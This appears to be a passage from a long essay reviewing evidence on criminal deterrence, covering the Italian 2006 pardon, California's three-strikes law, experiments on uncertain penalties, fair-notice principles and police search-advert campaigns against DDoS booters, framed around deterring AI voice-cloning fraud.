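These results all come from convictions, so they leave out offences the police never solved. The data would look the same whether recidivists committed fewer of the targeted offences or committed them more carefully. This matters more for online fraud than for burglary, because a fraudster who fears a long sentence can often hide his identity better next time.

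Philippe's main results also cover only cases that reached judgment within six months of the offence. That excludes long investigations, which a fraud using cloned voices and foreign bank accounts would usually require. When he added cases that took up to three years, he still found about 11% fewer targeted offences over the following year, so the time limit doesn't explain his result. But his main sample is mostly young men whose cases were simple enough to finish quickly. Their average age was 28, all already had a record, and half reoffended within four years.

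A first-time online offender might follow the news more closely than a repeat offender and have more to lose. The French law didn't raise sentences for people without a record, so the study doesn't directly test how they respond to a longer sentence. Philippe checked whether people with a single conviction, who now faced a minimum sentence if they repeated the offence, reacted faster than the rest, and found no sign that they did.

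The French offenders learned of the law in court, after committing at least two offences, which is a larger problem for anyone who hopes to deter AI misuse with a new statute. A man who clones voices alone has no co-defendant whose trial could teach him the law, and if the police never catch him, no judge will explain it to him. Philippe said in the interview that Sarkozy's campaign addressed voters, not criminals. By contrast, when Italy released thousands of prisoners under a pardon a year earlier, it told them individually what punishment they would face for another offence.

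## Italy, 2006: released prisoners were told their own extra sentence

In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon to relieve prison overcrowding. The pardon took up to three years off the sentence of almost anyone who had committed an offence before 2 May, with exceptions for crimes such as terrorism, kidnapping and mafia offences. On 1 August the prisons released nearly 22,000 people, more than a third of the country's prisoners.

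*Concessione di indulto* (Senato della Repubblica, 2006), the bill that the lower house sent to the senate, automatically revoked the pardon if a released prisoner committed an intentional offence within five years and got at least two years in prison for it. He then had to serve the rest of his old sentence on top of the new one.

Suppose two men were each sentenced to three years for burglary, one of them two years before the pardon and the other one year before. Both go home on the same day, the first with one year left to serve and the second with two. If each then commits a robbery that carries four years, the first will get five years and the second six.

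*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) used these differences to test whether the threat of a longer sentence prevents more crime. People who face longer sentences have usually done something worse, so comparing them with other offenders reveals little about deterrence. But among prisoners with the same original sentence, the remainder depended only on when they had entered prison, which should be unrelated to how likely they were to reoffend. People with long and short remainders were nearly identical in age, education and type of offence. Those with long remainders were slightly more likely to be Italian, but adjusting for nationality barely changed the results.

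The sample was 20,950 people, nearly all of them men, with an average age of 39 and an average remainder of 14.5 months. About 40% had committed drug offences and another 40% property offences, which include fraud in the Italian penal code. Within seven months, 11.5% were back in prison on a new charge. The rate was 12.9% among people whose remainder was short relative to their sentence and 10.2% among those whose remainder was long. Drago and colleagues estimated that each extra month of remainder reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points. At that rate, an extra year reduces it by about 1.9 points, or roughly a sixth.

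They also express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in reoffending for each 1% change in the expected sentence. If a new offence would bring a sentence as long as the old one, the average prisoner faced about 39 months plus the 14.5 left from his old sentence, or 53.5 months. One more month lengthens the expected sentence by 1.9% and cuts reoffending by 1.4%, which gives an elasticity of −0.74. Over a full year, they estimate it at between −0.43 and −0.47. Even these lower figures are large for this field, and they are hard to reconcile with the burglars who told interviewers that they never thought about prison.

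The response was similar for property and violent offenders, and for people under 25 and older people. But for people whose original sentence had been longer than 69 months, the estimated response was about a third of the average and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Drago and colleagues suggest that more dangerous prisoners are not deterred.

### A longer threat or a shorter stay?

The two burglars differ in another way. The man with the longer remainder has also spent a year less in prison, because

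original sentence = time served + remainder

Among people with the same original sentence, each extra month of threatened prison time means one month less already served. If time in prison makes people more likely to reoffend, for instance because they lose jobs and meet other offenders, then people released with more time left on their sentences would reoffend less even if none of them had heard of the condition.

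In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2017) concludes that the Italian data cannot separate these two explanations. Drago and colleagues assumed that time served doesn't increase later offending, based mainly on a study of prisoners in Georgia. Roodman reanalysed that study and doubts it. Most of the other strong studies he reviewed found that more time in prison led to more crime afterwards. His best guess is still that deterrence explains much of the Italian result.

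The French reform offers some support for that guess. The recidivists in Philippe's study served over three extra months but didn't commit more of the offences the reform didn't target. Those offences should have increased if a few more months in prison made people much more criminal. But the Italians' time served often differed by more than three months, so the French result doesn't settle the question.

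### What the prisoners knew

Philippe's remark that Italy told its prisoners individually what they would face is the most direct account of how they learnt the rule. Drago and colleagues had no data on what the prisoners believed. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, followed people for 17 months after their release under the same pardon and argue that they probably understood it. Anyone released a year early would notice, and these prisoners could discuss it with thousands of others in the same position. Prisoners also tend to know more about sentences than other people. In a 1968 Californian study that Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite, 62% of prisoners knew the maximum penalties for various serious crimes, compared with 25% of the rest of the population.

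The pattern of reoffending is also evidence that prisoners knew their own extra sentence. Reoffending fell as the time left on people's original sentences rose. If deterrence produced this pattern, many of them must have known roughly how much time they had left, because prisoners who had heard only that a new offence would bring "extra time" would have had no more reason to behave with 30 months left than with five. The number was easy to know, since a prisoner who had been counting the days to his release already had it.

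The released prisoners may not have known that they would have to serve the rest of their old sentence only if the new one was at least two years. A man thinking about shoplifting might not have realised that a few months in jail would leave his pardon intact. That mistake would have made the threat look bigger than it was, as the French television reports did for the 2007 law.

The extra sentence a released prisoner faced also affected other people's behavior. Drago and Galbiati (2012), in *Indirect Effects of a Policy Altering Criminal Behavior*, grouped the released prisoners by prison and by nationality, or by home region for the Italians. Each additional month in the average remaining sentence of the others in a man's group lowered his own chance of going back to prison by 0.16 percentage points, as much as an additional month in his own remaining sentence did. When they grouped the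 prisoners at random instead, the effect disappeared.

This looks like the opposite of what happened in France, where former accomplices didn't react to the rule that had lengthened a friend's sentence. But the Italians didn't need to learn anything from one another to change their behavior. A burglar whose partner refuses to take part because he faces two extra years in prison may stay at home too.

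### One extra year in Italy, 25 in California

California's three-strikes law of 1994 threatened a much larger penalty, again to people who could see that it applied to them. A "strike" is, roughly, a conviction for a serious or violent felony. After one strike, the sentence for any further felony doubled. After two, any further felony, even a fairly minor one, could bring 25 years to life.

The lower arrest rate that Nagin cited among Californians facing this penalty comes from *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007). Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had also been tried twice for strikeable offences but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, so the groups should have been similar apart from the penalty they faced next. Those with two strikes had 17–20% fewer felony arrests after their sentences.

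The prospect of an extra year in prison reduced reoffending in Italy by about a sixth, nearly as much as the prospect of 25 years to life did in California. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things over different periods. Still, the Californian penalty was many times larger, and it plainly didn't have many times the effect.

Impatience could explain most of this. From the Italian data, Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimate that the released prisoners gave each year in prison about 74% of the weight of the year before. At that rate, a three-year sentence counts as about 2.3 years and a 25-year sentence as only 3.8, so a sentence more than eight times as long carries less than twice the weight. By contrast, adding one year to a two-year sentence increases its weight by almost a third.

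The same arithmetic could also explain why some of the Italians didn't respond. They could have been just as rational as the others and still had little reason to care about the extra sentence. A man who commits serious crimes might expect eight years for the next one, and his remainder would start only after that. The first year of the remainder would then count for about 9% of a year served now, compared with 55% if it followed a two-year sentence.

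Some groups of prisoners differed from the average in ways that matter for fraud. Drug offenders gave each year 70% of the weight of the year before, while the best-educated prisoners gave it 99%, so they counted distant years almost in full. A long sentence may therefore deter an educated fraudster more than a typical prisoner. But the sample included few educated people, and all of them had already been to prison once.

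A known penalty can also change behaviour for the worse. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared American states over time and found that these laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run. They argue that a robber who knows he already faces life in prison has little more to lose by killing a witness, and something to gain.

### Turning 18

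In most American states the age of majority is 18. Teenagers know years ahead that it is coming, but usually nobody explains to them what will change. Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Crime and Expected Punishment*, found that at this age boys raised their estimates of the chance of jail, but by substantially less than the actual increase.

The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida arrest records to compare how often young people committed felonies just before and just after turning 18. The odds of offending fell by about 2%, and a fall of 11% or more was unlikely given their data. Drago and colleagues report that the leading explanation for this small response is poor self-control.

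Here is how the three cases compare:

| Case | New threat | How people could learn of it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian pardon | Up to three years on top of a new sentence | From the state, on release | About a sixth fewer back in prison for each extra year |
| Three strikes | 25 years to life for the next felony | From their own second conviction | 17–20% fewer felony arrests |
| Turning 18 | Adult courts and adult sentences | From general knowledge | About 2% lower odds of offending |

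The effect is smallest where nobody told the person anything. But 18-year-olds differ from released prisoners in other ways, and comparing crime just before and after the 18th birthday may miss deterrence. A 16-year-old who knows he will face adult courts at 18 might start to give up crime earlier, so little would change on the birthday itself. Arora (2023), in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, found evidence of this. When American states raised the age of majority between 2007 and 2015, juvenile crime went up, and younger age groups drove the increase. Teenagers apparently do notice when courts will start treating them as adults, even if they don't know the sentences.

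### Warnings in person

In focused deterrence, the police tell particular people face to face what will happen if they or their friends commit another act of violence. The best-known programme began in Boston in 1996. The authorities identified the gangs behind much of the city's youth violence and called their members to meetings. Police and prosecutors told them that if anyone in a gang shot somebody, the whole gang would face every penalty the law allowed, including for drug dealing and other offences. Youth workers offered them help, and local clergy told them the neighbourhood wanted the shooting to stop. When a gang ignored the warning, the authorities carried out the threat and told the other gangs why.

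In a 2019 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan pooled 24 evaluations of programmes like this. On average, crime fell moderately, with a standardised effect of about 0.38. None was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous evaluations found smaller effects.

The effect of the warning is hard to isolate because it always comes with other measures. A gang member who stops carrying a gun may have believed the prosecutor, but he may also have taken a job that a youth worker found him or listened to his pastor. Or his most violent friend may be in prison, after the police made an example of a neighbouring gang. The evaluations compare the whole package with ordinary policing. They show that a programme built around a personal warning can reduce violence, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of the warning alone.

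In Hawaii's HOPE programme, a judge warned people on probation that every violation, such as a failed drug test, would mean a short stay in jail almost at once. Roodman reports that 21% of them were arrested again within a year, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. But when researchers tried the same approach in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with about 1,500 people assigned at random, rearrests fell only from 44% to 40%, and new convictions didn't fall at all. A similar trial in Delaware found hardly any effect on crime.

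This counts against the idea that a clear personal warning is enough, since people in the new trials also heard an explicit threat from an authority that could carry it out. Judge Steven Alm, who created HOPE, attributes the different results to departures from his model, which he says combined sanctions with treatment and support. Roodman doubts that this explains the gap, since many people in the replications also got treatment. He adds that if Alm is right that swift, certain punishment needs so much help, deterrence looks even weaker.

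### Why the Italian threat was effective

The Italian threat was more personal than the French one because each prisoner had his own number of months. It was also simple enough to remember without a lawyer, apart from the two-year threshold. It came from the state that would enforce it and had just been holding him in prison, so a man threatened with another 14 months had less reason to doubt it than a French thief had to doubt a minister on television. Roodman thinks a threat this dramatic and personal may have been unusually effective at deterring crime, and that a general increase in sentences for some class of crime would be less effective.

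The extra sentence was certain only once a court had given someone two years or more for a new offence. It then followed automatically, without another trial. Getting caught was no more likely than before, and Drago and colleagues note that in 2006 the Italian police failed to find the offender in about 78% of reported crimes. The pardon therefore suggests that people respond to a longer sentence even when the chance of arrest stays low, if they know exactly what the sentence is.

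In October 1967 a heavily publicised British law made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on the road fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but the improvement largely faded within a few years. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman reviews, suggested that the publicity had made drivers overestimate the risk of getting caught, and that they gradually learned the real risk. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven. National publicity can therefore deter people for a while, provided it changes what they believe about getting caught.

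Every released prisoner in Italy got the same kind of threat, so we cannot tell from the data which of its features mattered most, or how much less effective a letter or a poster would have been. The HOPE trials also suggest that a threat with the same features can achieve little. Italy could reach all 22,000 prisoners because it had them in custody and knew their names. No government has that advantage with people considering their first AI fraud, so police have had to try other ways to reach strangers, such as showing warnings to people who search online for cyber-attack tools.

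## Experiments on vague penalties, and the case for fair notice

The released Italian prisoners knew their extra sentence to the month. A vaguer threat might frighten people more. A man who knows he would get exactly two years for a voice-cloning fraud can decide that the money is worth it. If he has no idea whether he would get six months or ten years, he might not attempt the fraud.

Harel, a law professor, and Segal, an economist, argued in *Criminal Law and Behavioral Law and Economics* (1999) that offenders would prefer an uncertain sentence and known odds of getting caught. The existing system does the opposite. Legislatures publish sentences and try to make them predictable, while the police say little about how likely they are to catch anyone. If Harel and Segal are right, this arrangement deters more than the one offenders would prefer.

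### Why offenders might prefer an uncertain sentence

Harel (2014), in *Behavioural Analysis of Criminal Law*, restates the argument with an example. Under one system, every convicted thief gets two years in prison. Under another, half get one year and half get three, at random. The average is two years either way, but a thief who cares less about distant years should prefer the lottery. He might avoid the second year, and at worst he serves a third, which matters less to him because it is further off.

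The effect is small at realistic rates of impatience. At the rate Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated for the Italian prisoners, a certain two-year sentence counts as 1.74 years. A one-year sentence counts as 1 and a three-year sentence as 2.29, so the lottery between them averages 1.64 and is only about 6% less frightening than the certain sentence.

People pay a fine all at once, so impatience doesn't matter, and Harel turns instead to prospect theory, an account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people would rather have $80 for certain than an 80% chance of $100. But most would also rather face an 80% chance of losing $100 than lose $80 for certain. A fine is a loss, so on this view offenders would prefer to gamble on its size.

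The argument about detection rests on a different finding, that people dislike ambiguity, meaning odds they don't know. Horovitz and Segal, in *The Ambiguous Nature of Ambiguity and Crime Control*, describe Daniel Ellsberg's standard illustration. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and blue. You win $100 if you guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. Nothing suggests that either colour is more likely in the second urn, yet most people prefer to bet on the first. In the same way, a thief should prefer a known 2% chance of arrest to one that might be 1% or 3%.

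If certainty deters offenders more than severity does, Becker's model implies that they like risk, which would also support Harel and Segal. Mungan and Klick question that inference in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, and an example of Harel's shows why it can fail. Suppose a conviction brings a $100 fine and does $100 of damage to a man's reputation, and his chance of conviction is 1%. His expected loss is $2. Doubling the fine raises it to $3, while doubling the chance raises it to $4, so he responds more to certainty even if he doesn't like risk.

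### A test with real fines

Harel later tested the argument with two colleagues, and his prediction about fines was wrong. Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 40 shekels each, about $8. In each of 27 rounds, a student could either stop with that amount or take another 30 shekels and risk being "caught" and fined. The fines ranged from 35 to 70 shekels, and the chance of getting caught ranged from 5% to 60%. At the end, a computer picked two rounds at random, and the students were paid what they had earned in those rounds.

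The experimenters varied how much the students knew about the fine. In some rounds it was fixed. In others a coin toss would choose between two fines, and in others still the students knew the two possible fines but not the odds of each. The experimenters used the same three setups for the chance of getting caught. On average, students always stood to gain by taking the extra money.

Take the rounds with a 30% chance of getting caught. With a fixed fine of 50 shekels, a student who takes the money ends up with 70 if he gets away with it and 20 if he doesn't:

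0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55 shekels on average

Now let a coin decide whether the fine is 40 or 60. The average fine is still 50, but he ends up with 70, 30 or 10:

0.7 × 70 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.15 × 10 = 55 shekels on average

Of the 44 students, 24 took the money when the fine was fixed and 17 when it depended on the coin. When the students knew neither the odds of the two fines nor whether their chance of getting caught was 20% or 40%, only four took the money.

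Across all the rounds, students took the money this often:

| Chance of getting caught | Fixed fine | Coin toss between two fines | Two fines, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Coin toss between two chances | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two chances, unknown odds | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Students broke the rule less often when they knew less about the chance of getting caught (reading down the table), as Harel and Segal would expect. But they also broke it less often when they knew less about the fine (reading across), the opposite of what Harel had predicted. Most of the reduction came from the coin toss. Replacing it with unknown odds reduced violations only slightly further, and that extra reduction may be due to chance.

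The results for detection also fit Becker's formula poorly. A coin toss between a 20% and a 40% chance of detection amounts to a 30% chance, so a calculating offender should treat it the same as a known 30% chance. In the rounds with a fixed fine of 50 shekels, 24 students took the money either way. But over all the rounds with a fixed fine, the share who took the money fell from 57% with the known chance to 45% with the coin toss.

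Baker and colleagues suggest that the students set the fine against the extra 30 shekels, rather than treating it as a separate loss, and so saw a gamble that paid on average. People tend to be cautious about gains. Harel accepts this as a possible explanation. It makes prospect theory consistent with the result but harder to apply, because the theory now predicts that offenders will like an uncertain fine if they think about the fine and dislike it if they think about the profit, and nobody can say in advance which a fraudster will think about.

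In a 2012 laboratory experiment, the economists Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness also found that uncertainty reduces offending. Participants chose whether to speed on an imaginary road, and they sped significantly less often when they were unsure about the enforcement regime. They also responded strongly to the expected cost of speeding. They were much more likely to speed under a regime they had voted for, presumably because it suited them.

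### From shekels to prison sentences

None of these experiments tested prison sentences, for which Harel's point about distant years may still hold. The stakes for the students were also small, about the price of a lunch. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that prisoners are much less averse to risk than students, and some prisoners may even enjoy it. A vague sentence could therefore encourage burglars even if it would deter students.

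A more basic limit is that even in the vaguest rounds, every student read both possible fines on a screen just before choosing, and so knew far more than the Tennessee burglars did. The experiment compares well-informed people with slightly less informed ones, so it doesn't support hiding a penalty altogether. A statute that allows "up to ten years" already leaves anyone who reads it quite uncertain about the sentence. And uncertainty can frighten only people who feel uncertain, which many of the men in Tunnell's study did not.

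Harel and Segal's advice about detection has held up better, though Segal himself, writing with Horovitz, calls their analysis "overly simplistic". Horovitz and Segal draw on experiments in which people facing a loss dislike unknown odds when the loss is unlikely but prefer them when it is likely. American police cleared only 16.3% of reported property crimes in 2005, while federal courts convicted 89.1% of the defendants charged in 2003. Horovitz and Segal therefore recommend that the authorities keep the chance of detection obscure and the chance of conviction clear.

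Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues, in *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, found the same pattern in survey answers about crime. Among people who thought detection unlikely, a vague sense of the risk deterred some offences more than a definite one with the same average, but the effect reversed among those who thought detection likely. A voice-cloning fraudster who puts his chance of arrest at around 2% belongs in the group that vagueness deters. But this study also relied on survey answers, and Barnum and Nagin write in a later paper that it remains unclear how much ambiguity influences whether people take real opportunities for crime.

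The sentence is therefore the weak point in the 1999 argument. American policy had relied on much the same assumption. McAdams and Ulen write in *Behavioral Criminal Law and Economics* that when Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in the 1980s, it told the commission to make sentences less variable, partly because it believed unpredictable sentences deter less. If the results from the Jerusalem students apply more widely, that reason may have been wrong. There are better reasons to publish a penalty, and they don't depend on deterrence.

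### No punishment without prior law

Lawyers call the main rule on fair notice *nulla poena sine lege*, no punishment without law. A court may punish someone only for an act that was already a crime when he did it, and only with a penalty that the law already allowed. Suppose a man uses a cloned voice to commit fraud by phone in March, when the maximum sentence is ten years, and the legislature raises it to fifteen in June. If the police catch him in July, the court still can't sentence him to more than ten. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the constitutions of the United States, Germany and Canada all include a version of this rule. Under a related principle called lenity, courts resolve doubts about the size of a penalty in the defendant's favour.

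Nobody has a similar right to know the odds of getting caught. If the police double their fraud squad in April, the man cannot complain that he relied on the smaller one.

Fair notice requires the state to publish the offence and the range of punishment, but not to tell anyone the exact sentence he would get. The US Supreme Court held in *Beckles v. United States* (2017) that the statutory range gives a defendant all the notice of his punishment that the constitution requires. The state usually doesn't have to check that anyone has read the statute either, since ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse. The people in Tucson who were wrong about the maximum sentences had therefore all had fair notice of them.

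A published penalty range protects even a defendant who has never heard of it, because his lawyer can hold the court to it. The evidence that hardly anyone knows the penalties is therefore not an argument against publishing them. If the statute allows ten years and the judge imposes twelve, an appeal court can correct the mistake. With a secret range, the defendant could not show the mistake, and a journalist would find it harder to notice that a court was exceeding the limit only for foreigners.

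Rulers have found secrecy useful for this reason. The Roman historian Suetonius writes that Caligula announced new taxes without publishing the rules, and that many people broke them out of ignorance as a result. When the public demanded to see the text, he had it posted in tiny letters in a cramped spot where nobody could copy it, so he plainly wasn't trying to deter anyone.

Publishing a range of penalties doesn't prevent arbitrary decisions within it. In 1982 a New York judge tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail for a defendant, which caused outrage, and he was formally censured. When Rudolph Giuliani was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, his office took over the cases of street drug dealers arrested by local police on one randomly chosen day each week, exposing them to harsher federal sentences. He said he wanted "a Russian roulette effect". Baker and colleagues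 describe the scheme but give no evidence that it deterred the dealers.

### Rules for citizens and rules for judges

Giuliani advertised his lottery, but a government could instead tell the public one thing and its judges another. In 1984 the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished conduct rules, which govern how citizens behave, from decision rules, which govern how judges and other officials deal with people who have misbehaved. Bentham had already noticed that a law against theft contains both, since it forbids stealing and orders judges to punish thieves. Usually both kinds of rule appear in a single published text.

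Dan-Cohen imagined a world in which citizens live in one soundproof room and officials in another, and the lawmaker can speak to either room without the other hearing. He called this "acoustic separation".

Telling citizens and judges different things would be useful for defences such as duress, which excuses someone who committed a crime because of a serious threat. Say a gang tells a man that it will break his legs unless he makes fraudulent calls. A decent judge might well acquit him. But if everyone knows about the defence, some people will give in to weak threats, and others will invent threats. If citizens and judges were in separate soundproof rooms, the lawmaker could tell citizens that threats excuse nothing and tell judges to acquit anyone whom a serious threat had overpowered.

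The same method would work for sentences. Citizens would hear that AI fraud brings fifteen years in prison, while judges would hear that about two years is appropriate. That would take Bentham's preference for apparent severity much further than advertising the statutory maximum does. Baker and colleagues point out that the police could also try to make people overestimate the chance of detection. Traffic police already do this. Horovitz and Segal report that Israeli traffic police used 100 dummy camera boxes to deter drivers.

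Dan-Cohen used the two rooms mainly to explain features of existing criminal law, and he knew that in practice the public can learn how judges apply it. Experienced offenders learn this best. The Tennessee prisoner who expected to serve about 13 months of an 18-month sentence had learned from serving time. People with no record mostly hear the version meant for the public, so an exaggerated penalty is most believable to people who were unlikely to offend anyway. It might also deter a beginner considering his first AI fraud, if he heard about it.

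### Who pays for deliberate vagueness

Many people would object to deliberately uncertain penalties even if they deterred crime. Suppose two men commit the same fraud, and a coin toss decides that one gets a year in prison and the other gets three. The second man serves two extra years to deter other people. Some philosophers, following Kant, hold that the state may never use a person merely as a means in this way. Harel, who is sympathetic to behavioural methods, concedes that one can often describe them as "manipulative and fraudulent".

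Baker and colleagues take the objection seriously but offer two replies. The first is that sentences already vary because judges weigh the details of each case, and the state could draw attention to that variation without adding to it. The second is Bentham's principle that a punishment should be no larger than it needs to be. If uncertainty deters, the state can shorten the average sentence without losing deterrence. This would benefit offenders as a group, though that benefit would be hard to explain to an individual serving a three-year sentence.

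The stronger objection concerns people who have done nothing wrong. The students always knew which choice could get them fined, but a badly written law leaves people unsure even of that. If a law bans "deceptive AI voices" without defining deception, a man who plans to use one to rob a grandmother still knows that it covers him. But a comedian who imitates a president, a film-maker who recreates a dead politician's speech, and a security tester hired by a bank to fool its phone line would have to guess. Some of them will give up lawful work to be safe.

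In the 1980s, John Calfee and Richard Craswell found that an unclear legal standard can weaken deterrence by giving offenders some hope of escaping liability, but can also lead cautious people to stay well within the law, since extra caution lowers their chance of trouble. Baker and colleagues mention research suggesting that the most law-abiding people may also be the most averse to risk. If that is right, vagueness mostly deters people who were unlikely to break the law anyway. Vague wording in an AI company's usage policy can have the same effect on its customers. A government may gain from keeping a hostile state guessing, and it doesn't owe that state clear rules, but citizens need clear rules to plan their lives.

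Unpredictable policing does much less of this damage. In *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (Scott Baker, not the Tom Baker who ran the student experiment) found that people who neither like nor fear risk are worse off under unclear law if larger violations bring heavier penalties or a greater chance of enforcement. Uncertainty about detection that comes from shifting police resources makes no difference to them. Tom Baker and his colleagues suggest short, intensive enforcement campaigns that the police announce in general terms, without saying where or for how long. A potential offender would still know what the crime is and the range of punishment it carries, but not whether the police were looking for him that week.

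## Police warnings to people looking for cyber-attack tools

A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes gamers who use booters to knock opponents offline and teenagers who use them to disrupt online exams. A month's subscription costs about $20, the customer needs hardly any technical skill, and many customers wrongly believe that they aren't breaking the law.

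Like the beginners whom lawmakers hope to keep from misusing AI, these customers are mostly young and depend on a tool that somebody else built. They also have to find the tool first, which gives the police a chance to reach them without knowing who they are.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for terms related to booters. The adverts warned that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

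In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined whether police warnings reduced attacks. Many booters work by sending small requests to ordinary servers, with the victim's address forged as the sender. The servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge had set up decoy servers that looked suitable for these attacks. When a booter tried to use them, the decoys recorded the victim's address but not who had ordered the attack.

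Collier and colleagues set the number of attacks on the UK and on the US to 100 in June 2016 and compared how fast each grew from there:

| Slope of the trend in attacks | 2017, before the adverts | While the adverts ran |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland also kept rising until April 2018, when police closed the largest booter. Attacks on the UK stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts ended, then jumped and began to grow again. Collier and colleagues call this "a clear and lasting reduction". That overstates the effect, since attacks mainly stopped growing, and only for seven or eight months, but it is still a striking result for so little money.

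The researchers doubt that fear of punishment explains the adverts' effect. Booter operators interviewed in 2014 weren't worried about the police, and people in the booter community assured one another that attacks did little harm and were effectively legal. An advert could undermine that belief in someone about to try a booter for the first time. If this is right, the adverts worked by teaching people that the act is a crime. Some may then have refrained because they thought it was wrong, which Gibbs called normative validation, rather than because they feared a sentence.

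### How far to trust the British result

The researchers knew where the victims were, but the adverts could only influence attackers in the UK. Attackers often choose targets in their own country. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites leaked records from one booter showing that 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If the British share was similar, about half of the attacks on the UK came from people abroad who never saw an advert.

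Suppose 100 attacks a week hit British targets, half of them ordered in the UK and half abroad, and both halves are on course to grow by 20%. If the adverts only stop the growth in the UK, the total still rises to 110. It stays at 100 only if British customers order 20% fewer attacks. A flat total therefore means that attacks from abroad levelled off at the same time, the adverts did more than discourage newcomers, or something else helped.

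Besides running the adverts, the NCA was visiting suspected offenders at home during this period and inviting some of them to workshops. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the visits, alone or together with the adverts, may have produced the effect. A British court had also just sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a booter called vDOS. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on the UK were about 20% below the expected level for three weeks after the sentencing, just as the adverts were starting. The sentencing can't explain a flat trend lasting until August, but the home visits might.

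The British campaign was also a single event in one country. Attack numbers are erratic, and a country's trend sometimes changes for reasons nobody identifies, so the natural next step was to run the adverts in other countries.

### Which adverts people clicked on

The Dutch police ran Google adverts in early 2021 and used them to compare different messages. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022) report the results in *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime*. The police and their partners chose 123 search terms, such as "how to ddos", "free stresser" (another name for a booter) and "ps4 booter". People who searched for one of these terms might see one of four adverts, shown in rotation, if they were under 35 or Google didn't know their age. In 14 weeks the adverts appeared 71,475 times and people clicked on them 4,457 times.

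Here are the four messages, with the share of appearances at the top of the search results that led to a click:

| Type | Headline | Rest of the message | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | Asks whether you want your friends to be unable to play because of your prank | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | It is illegal in the Netherlands under the Criminal Code | 7.6% |
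| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | Offers to explain the attacks and their impact on gaming | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | Suggests training to win e-sports competitions fairly | 5.4% |

Only the deterrent advert, which the police adapted from the British one, conveyed anything about the law. It attracted significantly fewer clicks than the social advert, and Moneva and colleagues conclude that a social message may engage potential offenders better.

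An advert may attract more clicks without deterring more people. Someone who reads "A DDoS attack is illegal" and believes it can give up the idea without clicking, and Google will count him as having ignored the advert. Someone who clicks on "Do you want to DDoS a game?" may be hoping to buy an attack. So the advert with the most clicks may have prevented the fewest attacks, and we can't tell from the click rates.

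Some of the people searching probably had no interest in attacking anyone. Searches jumped on 22 March, when a large attack hit the Netherlands, and many of the people searching that day may just have been reading about the attack.

Most people who clicked on the adverts read little or none of the longer message. Each advert led to a page with a video, an explanation of the law, and links about the consequences, including one about prosecution leading to prison or community service. About 85% of visitors left immediately. The rest, fewer than 500 people on these figures, stayed for an average of 17 seconds. A government that wants such people to know the penalty should therefore state it in the headline.

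### Seven campaigns in six countries

The Dutch police ran the same four adverts again in the autumn of 2021. They then coordinated a third campaign, from December 2021 to March 2022, in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. It had one advert about DDoS attacks, and added one about hacking and one about software for secretly controlling other people's computers.

Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven of these campaigns, leaving out the third Dutch one because it followed the second so closely. They used the same kind of data as Collier and colleagues, covering 2,061,759 attacks. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in attacks on the country where each campaign ran with the change in three or four countries that ran no adverts, such as Germany and France.

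| Campaign | What the DDoS advert conveyed about the law | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first | Illegal (one of four adverts) | +6% |
| Netherlands, second | Illegal (one of four adverts) | +30% |
| Denmark | Punishable | −27% |
| Finland | Punishable | +14% |
| Norway | Punishable, possibly with prison | −7% |
| Portugal | Criminal record, and more trouble finding a job | −36% |
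| Sweden | Punishable | +3% |

Only the Dutch rise of 30% and the Portuguese fall of 36% are statistically significant. Adverts against DDoS attacks seem unlikely to have caused the Dutch rise in attacks. If we attribute that rise to chance or an unrelated event, we should be equally willing to explain the Portuguese fall the same way. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that police shouldn't justify such campaigns solely by claiming that they reduce attacks.

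However, the study doesn't show that the adverts failed, because each comparison includes so few countries that the margins of error are very wide. The result for the first Dutch campaign is compatible with anything from a fall in attacks of about a quarter to a rise of nearly a half. Most police forces would consider a fall of a quarter worth €2 a click.

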